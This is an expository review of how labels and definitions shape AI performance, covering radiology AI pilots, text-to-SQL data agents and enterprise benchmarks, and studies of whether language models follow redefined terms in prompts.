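In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) give the full account of the five pilots that MIT Sloan Management Review later summarised for managers. For 11 months in 2019, they followed 23 managers in a large hospital's radiology department, most of whom were also practising radiologists. The researchers observed 31 meetings about AI tools and held 22 interviews.

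The managers picked the five tools largely for their impressive published results. They then tested each one on the hospital's own images, with labels from the hospital's own experts:

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.99 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Mammography | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
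| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85–0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79–0.91, depending on the region | One of four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist's outlines |

(The brain tumour scores measure how well two outlines overlap. The others are AUROCs or similar measures.)

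None of the tools met expectations. Lebovitz and colleagues don't give the pilots' scores, so readers can't tell how far each tool fell short. Some disappointment was likely even with perfect labels, because when a tool is chosen for its outstanding test score, that score is often partly due to luck.

### An average of opinions

Doctors use bone age to manage growth disorders. To estimate it, a radiologist compares an X-ray of a child's hand with the pictures in an atlas and finds the closest match. Hospitals use different atlases and methods, radiologists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, and no further test can show who is right.

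Suppose the developers' three radiologists read a hand as 9, 10 and 11 years old, and the label is their average, 10. A tool that outputs 10 is scored as correct, though two of the three radiologists would say it was a year off. If a second hospital uses an atlas that puts the same hand at 11, the same tool is a year off there. Its high reported score showed that it had learned to reproduce one panel's average. When the pilot went badly, one manager wondered whether the algorithm had been "taught" differently from the hospital's own radiologists.

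### What the mammography tool was compared with

The published accounts of the mammography labels conflict. Lebovitz and colleagues list them as biopsy results, but also quote a manager's complaint that the "readers" hadn't looked at patients' earlier images. In an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, the same researchers write that the labels came from a panel of radiologists who each saw a single mammogram. One way to reconcile these accounts is that biopsies supplied the correct answers, and the panel supplied the human score that the tool beat by 0.11. If so, the 0.93 was based on good evidence, but the comparison with radiologists was unfair, because a radiologist who ignored earlier images in clinical work would be committing malpractice.

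Doctors order biopsies when something looks suspicious, so a cancer that nobody suspected may not get a positive label, just like sepsis that nobody suspected.

The hospital's pilot mostly checked the tool against weaker evidence than biopsies, which may have made the tool look worse than it was. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that American radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram. If the pilot's radiologist recognised 88 of 100 cancers, a perfect tool would flag all 100, and the pilot would count 12 of its correct answers as false alarms. One manager said the model and the radiologist were each wrong in many cases.

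Other failures had little to do with labels. The brain tumour tool's outline included part of a patient's scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The managers noticed that its developers had used cleaner, research-grade images, so better outlines on those images might not have helped.

### The know-how that labels leave out

A label such as "malignant" records know-what, the answer an expert gave, but not the know-how she used to reach it. A radiologist compares a mammogram with earlier ones, considers the patient's age and family history, orders an ultrasound if she's unsure and discusses hard cases with colleagues. The breast ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when nobody can check an answer, an expert's judgment is good enough to act on because of this know-how.

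Their evidence best supports a narrower point. Much of what the managers found missing was information, such as earlier mammograms and family history, that developers could give to both the people who label the images and the model. Skill in weighing that information is harder to write down, but a model trained on reliable outcomes might not need to imitate it. How labellers reached their answers matters most for assessments like bone age, where the label is an opinion that can't be checked against anything else.

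The managers also changed the meaning of one label. The chest X-ray tool sorted images into "normal" and "abnormal" so that radiologists could read urgent ones first. For the pilot, the managers reclassified an enlarged heart as "normal", which changed how many patients moved up the queue. An enlarged heart is still medically abnormal, so a researcher who later relied on these labels would underestimate how many patients had abnormal X-rays.

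The hospital took three of the five tools further. The chest tool only reordered the queue and radiologists would still make every diagnosis, so the managers could tolerate false alarms. They also went ahead with the bone age and tumour tools, partly because the hospital's existing methods were so uncertain. One manager called its way of measuring tumours "horrible". The future of the two breast tools was unclear. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the managers decided to design a new breast cancer tool with better labels.

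These pilots tested frozen models from 2019, so they are outdated as evidence about radiology AI. But the problem with the labels doesn't depend on the model's age. A much better model trained on the same bone-age averages would match them more closely, but it still couldn't show which atlas was right.

### Different problems, different remedies

Surgeons at the Goodman entered procedure codes to get a room ready and fit operations into the day, long before anyone wanted to train a model on the codes. The radiologists who labelled images tried to label them correctly, but some had less information than they would have had with a real patient. So developers who use existing records should ask what else the entries were for, and those who commission new labels should ask what information the labellers had.

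The specialties' ways of timing operations are probably working meanings, since a newcomer who started timing too early might well be corrected. The surgeon's misleading codes may be only her own habit. The clerks knew about it, but that doesn't mean her colleagues would have told a new surgeon to do the same.

### Would it have helped to involve the clerks?

Bhardwaj and Faraj often began their analysis from moments that participants had described as a breakdown or mismatch. This is a good way to find problems, but it gives little sense of how common they are. The study doesn't include counts of the operations with misleading codes or the patients who missed out on priority. It also doesn't include results on how well the system worked, or a comparison with a version built with the clerks.

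A clerk in the design meetings could probably have explained the problem with same-day cancellations, since one explained it to the researchers in two sentences. Clerks could also have warned the developers about the codes, but the surgeons would still have had their reasons for choosing them. Clerks might also have brought in unwritten priorities that patients would object to.

*Bridging Algorithms and Appointments* (Nova, Pruitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed with schedulers as well as surgeons. It recommends where an orthopaedic operation should take place, and staff can override it. This early report covers the design and planned rollout but doesn't compare outcomes, so it can't show whether the schedulers' involvement made the tool better.

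A hospital could fairly easily test whether correcting its records improves predictions of how long operations take. It could train one model on the records as they are and another after clerks have corrected the codes and durations, then compare both models' predictions with the time new patients actually spend in the operating room. Priority would be harder to test, because the hospital would first have to decide whether a patient with cancer should go before one who has waited a year.

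## Language models working from company documents and databases

The sepsis and scheduling models learned from old records, but a data agent reads the records directly. A data agent is a language model that answers questions by writing and running database queries, like the assistant that counted 800 resolved tickets. Most agents write their queries in SQL, the standard database language, and researchers call this task text-to-SQL.

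### One question, four decisions

Suppose a manager at a software company asks its data agent how many active customers the company has. The data dictionary defines an active customer as one with a paid-up contract. To get from the question to a number, the agent has to make four decisions:

| Decision | What the agent chooses | What it goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Active" means paid up, not recently logged in | Data dictionary |
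| Table | The sales team's list of contracts | Description of the table |
| Filter | Contracts with the status "active" | Description of the column |
| Figure | A count of customers, since some have two contracts | The manager's question |

The list has 10,000 active contracts belonging to 9,000 customers, so the agent answers 9,000. But account managers leave a contract marked "active" for 60 days after a customer stops paying, while they try to win the customer back. This applies to 1,200 of the customers, so the right answer is 7,800.

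The agent chose the wrong filter because it didn't know the account managers' working meaning. An analyst who knew about the 60 days would also have used a different table and counted customers with paid invoices. The right answer also depends on who is asking. If the head of the account managers wants to know how many customers her staff are looking after, 9,000 is correct.

### Members who had lost their membership

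Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, tested 14 models on a database where almost the same thing happens. They simulated a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders and copied its records into 235 tables. They withheld the simulation's account of what had happened from the models and used it to grade the answers.

One of the 210 tasks was to find out whether discount offers had paid off, separately for members and non-members. When a bank declines a member's card, the member loses the benefits after seven days, but the contract stays on record for weeks. Only three models got the task right. Twenty-four of the failed runs used the contract dates to decide who was a member, and seven of those had every other figure right to within a few dollars.

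The three successful models rebuilt each membership from the billing history and checked the result against orders that had received a member benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the contract dates, found 1,057 orders that should have had a benefit under its rule but didn't, and started over. A model can therefore discover an unwritten rule if a second record shows it. An agent could use invoices in the same way to find the software company's 1,200 customers who have stopped paying.

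Other tasks depended on easily missed facts. One was to count the location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app sends a report every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only the hourly ones. Of the 47 completed runs, 46 got all 12 months wrong. GPT-6 Astra identified this discrepancy and wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway.

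In another group of tasks, the models had to cut the budget for courier bonuses, which the company pays to avoid more expensive surge pay at busy times. When the prompt explained this purpose in a sentence or two and mentioned that the company had withheld some bonuses at random, which allows a fair comparison, the average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, solving 34.8% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6%. Many of the tasks involve forecasting or catching fraud, which are hard even when every definition is clear, so these figures don't measure how often the models misunderstood a definition. The researchers work for TextQL, which sells data agents. They ran each model only once per task at each setting.

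They also made the database tidier than a real one by leaving out old tables that contradict current ones, because including them would have made the right answer depend on undocumented conventions. The consultants who helped design the database called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems, so a real company's data would probably be harder to work with.

### When the definition is missing

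Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, come closer to isolating the effect of missing definitions. They collected 1,066 real questions from one enterprise, on subjects such as finance and human resources, and experts wrote the correct query for each. Almost all of the questions (96%) require knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema, the list of the database's tables and columns. Eight AI systems tried the questions with the schema alone, with a long document that covered the relevant rules, and with only the few rules that mattered. Human experts tried 212 of the same questions:

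| | Schema only | With long document | With key rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, the best AI system | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Human experts | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

(On all 1,066 questions, Claude Code scored 6.8%, 15.9% and 21.4%.)

Missing definitions were the experts' main problem. They answered a third of the questions correctly without the key rules and more than four-fifths with them. Claude Code gained only 14 points from the same rules, so most of its failures had other causes. In some cases, it may have read a stated definition and then disregarded it. Long queries also caused failures. Even with the key rules, no system got much more than one in ten right on the roughly one-third of questions with the longest correct queries.

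Liao and colleagues also categorized 982 failures of another model, Qwen 3.6 Max. The main error in 54.6% of them was a wrong filter, and filtering was also the step where the agent counting active customers went wrong.

All eight systems scored close to zero on the 351 finance questions, whatever help they had. Errors in the answer key probably don't fully explain these scores. The experts missed only 34 of the 212 questions in their sample, so if it had the usual share of finance questions, about 70, they matched the key on at least half of those.

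The models in this test date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that experts built the documents around the rules needed to answer the questions. If a rule were unwritten, like the account managers' 60 days, the model would perform as it did in the first column of the table.

Good descriptions of the data help. In *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 30 questions about data that Intel collects from customers' computers, giving it the right tables for each. It answered 13 correctly. With explanations from Intel's data dictionary it answered 17, and with example queries as well it answered 25. An automatic check for malformed queries brought the total to 27. The test is small, and the data dictionary added only four correct answers. The researchers think the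 examples mainly taught the model how to structure a query, but examples can also carry working meanings, because an analyst who knows about the 60 days will have written a filter that allows for them.

### Cryptic names and crowded databases

An agent can have the right definition and still not find the column it refers to. In SAP's business software, a delivery date can appear under the name BSTLDAT. Elkholy, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such names in *DoubleAgent*. They took 276 questions from Spider 2.0, a widely used benchmark, and replaced the words in its table and column names with German abbreviations, so that "customer" became KND. The questions and the data stayed the same. An existing agent's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 10.9% without explanatory documents, and from 53.6% to 29.3% with them.

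Elkholy and colleagues then built their own agent, which could look up the abbreviations in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about the database. They report that accuracy recovered from 10.9% to 43.6%, but those figures come from two different agents. In a fairer comparison, where their agent had documents available both times, it scored 40.9% without the graph and 55.1% with it. The graph was better than most companies could expect, because the researchers built it from the original, readable names. All of the agents ran on GPT-5-Mini, and a stronger model might lose less accuracy.

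Cryptic names are an easier problem than working meanings. KND always stands for "customer", so a complete glossary would solve the problem. An agent also has an obvious reason to look up a strange abbreviation, but no such reason to look up a familiar word like "active" in the list of contracts.

Large databases are also hard for language models to query. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from the private databases of three organisations, with 812 tables in all. Of the 9,128 questions in the current version, only 254 are based directly on the organisations' own queries and reports, and the rest recombine pieces of those queries. The best score was 11.4%, from the agent ReFoRCE running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. ReFoRCE had scored 62.9% on a version of the Spider 2.0 benchmark, though with a different model.

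The recombined questions make it possible to separate local knowledge from complexity. ReFoRCE's average accuracy across seven models was:

| Type of question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Simple, needs local knowledge | 32.0% |
| Complex, needs no local knowledge | 7.2% |
| Complex, needs local knowledge | 5.4% |

So complexity hurt performance more than missing local knowledge did. But "local knowledge" here means facts such as the Stata building's code, 32, which an agent can find in another table. The benchmark doesn't test what happens when a team uses a term differently from its official definition.

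When the researchers told the models which tables and columns to use and how to connect them, ReFoRCE's average accuracy across all the questions doubled, from 9.5% to 18.9%. Hints about local knowledge and how to break up the question raised it only to 25.9%. A company whose agent keeps choosing the wrong tables might gain more from deleting old tables than from rewriting its definitions.

### When the answer key is wrong

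The Spider 2.0 benchmark seems to be nearly solved. When *Spider 2.0* (2024) introduced the benchmark, the best model, o1-preview, completed 21.3% of the tasks. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page lists the same model at 23.6% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions. By September 2026, the top score on that version was 96.7%, according to Tomitsuka and colleagues. Two-thirds of its questions use public datasets, which tutorials explain, so a high score doesn't show that a model could handle a private database.

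The benchmarks' official answers are also in doubt. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose official queries were public in August 2025, and in 52.8% of a set of 498 questions from BIRD, another popular benchmark. One BIRD question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12. Its accompanying note defines this as "K-12", which includes kindergarten, and the official answer counts the kindergarten children too. A model that correctly left them out could be marked wrong.

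Such errors change which agent looks best. After Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, one agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to first among 16.

Jin and Zhu's count of disputed answers includes ambiguous questions, so some of those answers aren't mistakes. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers found many tasks with several valid queries that give different correct results. If a question about active customers has two reasonable answers, 9,000 and 7,800, and the key lists only 9,000, an agent that answers 7,800 fails. The maintainers have updated the answers since the audit, so the 96.7% score is based on a different version of the key. It's still hard to tell how much of the rise came from better understanding of databases and how much from learning what this key counts as correct.

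### What LinkedIn and OpenAI built

Companies that use data agents give them much more than a data dictionary. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele et al., 2025) describes a chatbot for employees at LinkedIn, which has millions of data tables. When an employee asks for the latest click-through rate (the share of people who click on something they see), the meaning depends on whether the employee works on notifications or search.

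When "click-through rate" has two meanings, LinkedIn's chatbot uses the employee's job to choose between them. Software analyzes three months of past queries, groups tables that the same people tend to use, and links each group to the teams that use it most. When an employee asks a question, the chatbot starts with the tables linked to their team. Someone in search will probably get the search team's click-through rate, even if nobody has written down how the two differ. The chatbot also draws on wiki pages, code, example queries and explanations that employees type in.

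Experts judged 53% of the chatbot's answers to the company's own test questions correct or close to correct. The chatbot ran on models from the GPT-4o generation, so a newer version should do better. But using the asker's team as a guide won't help much with questions that cross teams. A finance manager comparing the two click-through rates can select other product areas by hand if she knows that the definitions differ. The chatbot also lists its assumptions beside each query, which helps employees who can recognise a wrong assumption.

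Past queries are a promising source of working meanings. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) condensed them into reference cards and tested the cards on 300 BEAVER questions, but the results were inconclusive.

OpenAI has a similar agent for its own staff. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) explains that the company has 70,000 datasets, and that some similar tables differ in whether they include logged-out users. The agent reads the code that builds each table to find out what the table leaves out. It also searches internal messages and documents, and can save users' corrections. When one employee asked why use of a feature had dipped in December, the agent found that a logging fault had caused the system to undercount it since mid-November.

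If a question is unclear, OpenAI's agent asks what the user means. If nobody replies, it uses a default, such as a date range of the last seven or 30 days. The company gives no accuracy figures and sells the tools it used to build the agent, so its account is useful for understanding the design but isn't evidence that the design works.

Reading code is a good idea, but it will reveal a working meaning only if software applies that meaning. The support desk's 72-hour figure is somewhere in the ticketing system's settings or code if the system closes silent tickets automatically, but not if staff close them by hand. The account managers' 60 days wouldn't be in the code either.

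### The semantic layer

A company can also make some of these decisions for the model with a semantic layer, a maintained set of executable definitions that fixes how each business term is computed from the database. An analyst at the software company might define "active_customers" once, as the number of customers whose latest invoice is paid. The agent then requests "active_customers" by name and doesn't have to choose a table or write a filter. Every report that uses the definition gives 7,800, and if the definition is wrong, the analyst can correct it in one place.

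A semantic layer should prevent many wrong filters, at least for the terms it covers. Tomitsuka and colleagues mention semantic layers as one way companies with mature databases cope with their data's peculiarities, but they left one out of their test to avoid measuring how well models use it. EntSQL and BEAVER don't include one either, so none of these benchmarks shows how much a semantic layer would help.

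Its main weakness is that it gives a term one meaning when teams may use it in several ways. The head of the account managers still needs the 9,000 figure, and LinkedIn's search and notifications teams would each need their own click-through rate. The company can add a second definition, such as "customers_in_care", but then the agent again has to work out which one the person means. Choosing between two documented definitions is still easier than discovering the difference from the data, and the agent can show the user both.

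A semantic layer can also make a mistake harder to notice. If the analyst trusted the data dictionary and filtered on the status "active", every report that uses the layer would give 9,000. A manager who checked the agent's answer against two dashboards would find the same wrong number on both.

### Writing down where a rule fails

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a way to record what official documents leave out. They argue that organisations usually give an AI system the rule for normal cases, while experienced staff also know when the rule breaks down and what to check. They divide the missing knowledge into four gaps, which the software company could have in these forms:

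| Gap | What is missing | At the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the rule stops working | "Active" doesn't mean paid up during the 60 days |
| Runtime value | A fact about the present case | Whether this customer is in the 60 days |
| Responsibility | Who has to find that out | Nobody has to ask the account manager |
| Learning | What a failure changes in the rule | After a bad report, staff add "be careful with status" |

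Their method for filling the gaps is called O-I-B-A-R, after its five stages. Applied to the same company, it might go like this:

1. **OPEN:** State a judgment that could fail, such as "a contract marked active is paid up".
2. **IS:** Say when it holds. It holds for customers whom no account manager is trying to win back.
3. **BUT:** Describe a real case where it failed. One customer stopped paying in March, and the contract was still active in April because the account manager hoped to save it.
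4. **ACTION:** Act on what the comparison shows. The agent leaves out customers whom account managers are trying to win back.
5. **RESULT:** See what happens. If the count still doesn't match the finance department's, perhaps because some customers are disputing a bill, the rule needs another factor.

The failure in the third stage must be a concrete case, because simply reversing the second stage would add no information. Between the third and fourth stages, the analyst looks for the one factor that separates the two cases and turns it into a question: is an account manager trying to win this customer back? Li and Zhao call this kind of question a "suspension" while its answer is unknown. The agent can look up the answer if the database contains it. Otherwise, it has a specific question to ask a person, which is more useful than an instruction to pass "complex cases" to a human.

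O-I-B-A-R is a proposal, and nobody has shown that it improves an AI system's decisions. Li and Zhao list five hypotheses, including that rules with recorded failures will lead to fewer wrong actions, but have tested none of them. They provide only a short program. It confirms that a system recording just the normal condition can't distinguish a known exception from a question that still needs an answer, but this follows from how they set up the problem. They also acknowledge that psychologists and AI researchers have used contrasting cases in similar ways for decades.

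The method can also miss working meanings because it starts from failures that somebody noticed. The account managers don't consider the 60 days a failure, and the support agents don't consider their 72-hour rule one. These meanings may go unrecorded until a wrong figure embarrasses someone.

Li and Zhao also warn that staff may stop reporting failures if the reports can be traced to them. If each case has a probability p of revealing a new factor, the chance that T cases in a row reveal none is (1 − p)^T. After 60 cases without a new factor, a company could be 95% confident that p is below about 5%, since 0.95^60 ≈ 0.05. But this assumes that the cases are independent and that people report what they see. An account manager who expects trouble for keeping unpaid contracts active has a good reason not to report doing so.

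## Whether a model follows a definition that contradicts common usage

Suppose the support company writes its 72-hour rule into the policy, so that "resolved" officially means the customer confirmed the fix or didn't reply for three days. The company then puts this definition in its AI assistant's prompt. In ordinary English, a problem isn't resolved just because someone stopped writing about it. The best models of late 2026 almost always use the written definition in simple tests, but some other current models often don't, and models still have trouble with real documents.

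### A definition competes with what the model has learned

A language model picks each next word using probabilities learned in training. A definition in the prompt changes those probabilities without erasing the old association. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, measured the change in Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024. They told it to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and had it complete sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Across 870 word pairs, the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" here) rose from 0% to 59%, while the average probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%.

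When an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" followed the redefinition, the model went back to preferring "mouse". Without the redefinition, the same sentence had almost no effect. At the support company, the prompt might contain the policy followed by dozens of tickets in which customers complain that their problem "still isn't resolved". Those complaints could weaken the policy's definition in the same way, though the experiment covered only one model and a stronger one may resist better.

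### Swap the name, then change the definition

A user can test whether a model follows a policy's definition of "resolved" or the word's usual meaning by asking it to sort 100 tickets into "resolved" and "open" under the new policy. Suppose 50 tickets have a confirmed fix, 30 have gone silent and 20 are still in discussion. The model should call 80 resolved, counting the silent tickets along with the fixed ones.

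The next step is to keep both definitions but swap the names, so that "open" now describes tickets with a confirmation or three days of silence. A model that follows the definitions will call the same 80 tickets "open", while a model that relies on the names' usual meanings will keep calling the confirmed ones "resolved".

The next step is to put the names back and change the definition of "resolved" to confirmation only, which should lower the count from 80 to 50. Only the 30 silent tickets show whether the model followed the change, because both definitions treat the other 70 alike. A model that ignored the change would still score 70%, so it is better to report how many of the 30 the model reclassified. If it reclassified 24, it followed the change 80% of the time, even though its overall accuracy was 94%.

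*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) swapped the names of two built-in Python functions and found that models preferred code that used the names in the usual way, even though the swap had made that code wrong.

### Riots that don't count as riots

Political scientists sort texts into categories using codebooks, which define each category and explain how to apply it. In one codebook for violence in Pakistan, a riot can't involve state forces. If a mob beats up police officers who raided a gambling den, most people would call it a riot, but under the codebook it counts as a "violent political demonstration".

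Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, gave this codebook to two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, and had them sort thousands of reports into its 12 categories. The models scored 0.53 and 0.57 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, where 1 is perfect. Both did worse when the researchers swapped the category names or replaced them with neutral ones like LABEL_1. These changes wouldn't affect a model that relied on the definitions.

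Halterman and Keith also added an odd rule to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant. A model passed only if it applied this rule when the codebook and the document both mentioned elephants, and labeled documents as usual in all other cases. Both models did poorly. In one comparison, Mistral did better with the category names alone than with names and definitions.

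GPT-4, a larger model, seems to have had a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) had it decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used a scale from −1 to 1, where guessing would score 0. GPT-4 scored 0.83 when each definition was attached to the right label and averaged 0.74 when the definitions were shuffled.

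Mohammadi and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models generally prioritize the definitions. But they appear to have graded the answers against the original labels. If so, a model that followed the shuffled definitions perfectly would have averaged about −0.2. (Of the five wrong ways to arrange three definitions, three leave one definition in place and would score 0, and two leave none in place and would score −0.5.) GPT-4's score of 0.74 would then mean that it mostly followed the names. It did detect some conflicts, though. It declined to answer when the researchers gave it plainly wrong definitions for this task, which none of the three smaller models did.

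### From π = 462 to the models of 2026

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the choices. The smallest model in every family scored above chance, but in more than half the families the largest model scored at chance or below. This is probably because larger models had learned the usual meaning more firmly. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered in still larger models on six of the contest's eleven tasks.

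In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) made the test harder. They gave 15 constants new values, some plausible and some absurd (π became 4.5, 500 or −10), or replaced one constant with another. They also redefined units, such as making a minute last 100 seconds. The questions ranged from multiplying π by three to calculating the Earth's surface area. Larger models used the memorised values more often and were more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. Different prompts changed how often this happened but didn't prevent it.

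These results no longer describe the best models. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested current models on 1,244 redefinition questions from the contest. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition changed their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 63.0% with the redefinition, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The leading models' results therefore don't show that a company's own model will pass. The retest didn't include the longer calculations from *Pitfalls of Scale*.

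### Contracts are harder

Contracts often redefine familiar words. One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A. A later clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, so it doesn't cover misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list.

Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 questions of this kind, deliberately over-representing difficult ones. Supplying the contract's definition raised the model's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. The definition fixed 163 of the 320 original errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones.

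The causes of the 157 remaining errors are unclear. A model attributed 53 to the ordinary meaning, 39 to faulty questions and 35 to missing links to other information, but nobody has properly checked its classifications. A model also wrote the questions and official answers. One of the researchers reviewed nine contract questions, mostly ones that two checking models had disagreed about, and found six invalid or impossible to settle from the available text. The 84.0% is therefore a rough guide to how well GPT-5.6 Terra reads contracts.

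On a separate set of 671 contract questions built around definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the contract's own wording, but only to 90.3% with a model's paraphrase. A company that summarises its definitions to save space may therefore lose details a model needs to answer correctly.

### Moderation policies used as prompts

Online platforms used to turn their content rules into guidelines for human labellers and then train a classifier on the labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a newer approach, where the platform puts its policy directly into a language model's prompt and can update its moderation by editing the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way.

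The approach depends on the model using the platform's definition of words like "toxic". Telling another player "you are awful at this" may be toxic under a game's rules, but it isn't hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five sets of comments, each with its own definition. Narrower definitions led the models to label fewer comments as toxic, and broader ones led them to label more. But an improved prompt corrected only 34.8% of the labels that models had got wrong without it, and confident mistakes were especially hard to fix.

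These findings are compatible, because a definition can change the total without getting the individual comments right. Suppose a model labels 300 of 1,000 comments as toxic, and only 200 meet the platform's narrower definition. Given that definition, the model might cut its count to exactly 200 and still include 60 comments that don't qualify, while missing 60 that do. A platform that checked only the total would be satisfied. The models' confidence wouldn't warn it either, since Casanova and colleagues found similar confidence whether the definition was right or wrong for the task. (People also disagree about toxicity, so some of the models' uncorrected "mistakes" may be errors in the human labels.)

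Small changes in a policy's wording can also alter decisions about the same post. *Case as Judge* (2026) therefore proposes storing past cases with their decisions. A new post is decided by a vote among the stored cases that are similar enough to it, and the platform changes its policy by relabelling the cases. This avoids the wording problem, but someone still has to decide each stored case correctly.

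Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object that a platform's policy is only one of several sets of instructions a model follows, and that the developer's instructions take priority. They also argue that human moderators learn about their community by applying its rules and debating difficult cases, and that they would lose this knowledge if a model took over. The paper reports no new measurements, but the second point matters for any rule with unwritten exceptions.

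### Ignored, half-applied or taken too literally

A model can fail to use a definition properly in different ways. Suppose the support agents all apply the 72-hour rule, but with an unwritten exception that they leave a ticket open if the customer's automatic reply says she is on holiday.

| Failure | What the assistant does | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the definition | Leaves all silent customers' tickets open | Its answers stay the same when the definition changes |
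| Applies it only to easy cases | Closes a silent ticket that ended with "thanks", but not one that ended with "still broken" | Its answers change for clear cases but not for borderline ones |
| Applies it too literally | Closes the ticket of a customer who is on holiday | It matches the written rule but not what experienced agents do |

Small models have often ignored definitions, as the name swaps showed. A model can also fail more subtly, by reading a changed definition as the one it already knows. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge whether definitions were correct. In 78 cases, both of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, accepted a falsified definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes they filled in the missing part, or noticed the problem and accepted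 the definition anyway. If models also fill in missing parts when they apply a definition, they may put back a condition that a company removed on purpose.

In an example of the second failure, Halterman and Keith found that Mistral labelled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. Easy tests can miss such errors. When Wu and Xiao had a model find particular clauses in contracts, supplying the definitions changed the score by at most 0.3 points, probably because the task seldom depends on exactly what a term covers.

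There is little direct evidence about whether models follow definitions too literally. Wu and Xiao report that glossaries sometimes led models to apply a special meaning where the ordinary one was right, and that stating each definition's scope reduced some of these effects. But in both their contract test and the π test, the written definition counts as correct, so closing the holiday customer's ticket would count as a success. To detect this failure, the company would need to have experienced agents judge some borderline tickets without seeing the model's answers.

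### Training, new names and examples

Fine-tuning on coded examples has produced the largest gains. After Halterman and Keith trained Mistral on about 21,000 coded reports from Pakistan, its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. On a set of American protest reports, which had longer articles and fewer examples, it rose only from 0.65 to 0.72. The trained model agrees with the human coders more often, but it may have learned what they meant by "riot" from the examples, without using the codebook's definition. If that definition changed, the model might keep applying the old one. Repeating the name swap after training would help to show whether it follows the definitions.

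Renaming a term takes less work, but the results are mixed. Neutral labels made Halterman and Keith's models less accurate. But when Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 12.7% of questions about invented words wrong, compared with 36.5% for common words with new meanings. A descriptive name such as "confirmed_or_silent" might work better than a neutral label or an invented word, because its ordinary meaning fits the definition, but neither study tested this.

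Examples don't always help. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, a single worked example stopped performance from falling steadily as models got larger, on all the tasks. In the tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, adding examples to the definitions raised the small model Phi-3's score from 0.38 to 0.62 on posts about mental health, but lowered GPT-4's from 0.80 to 0.70 on pairs of sentences. Neither experiment separated borderline examples from ordinary ones. It would make sense to add a few borderline cases and test the model on different ones, since it could copy the answers it has seen.

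### When the definition isn't in the prompt

The leading models now have more trouble obtaining the right definition than following it. The same problem arises with company databases when nobody has recorded their working meanings. Without the definition, GPT-6 Astra had an error rate of 36.5% on redefined common words, compared with 4.2% on words that kept their usual meaning.

The model may also give no sign that it lacks the definition. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash the same questions ten more times, it repeated 41% of its errors identically every time. For redefined common words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones (an AUROC of 0.46). Asking it to define the term before answering raised its accuracy only from 70% to 71%, whereas giving it the real definition raised it to 97%.

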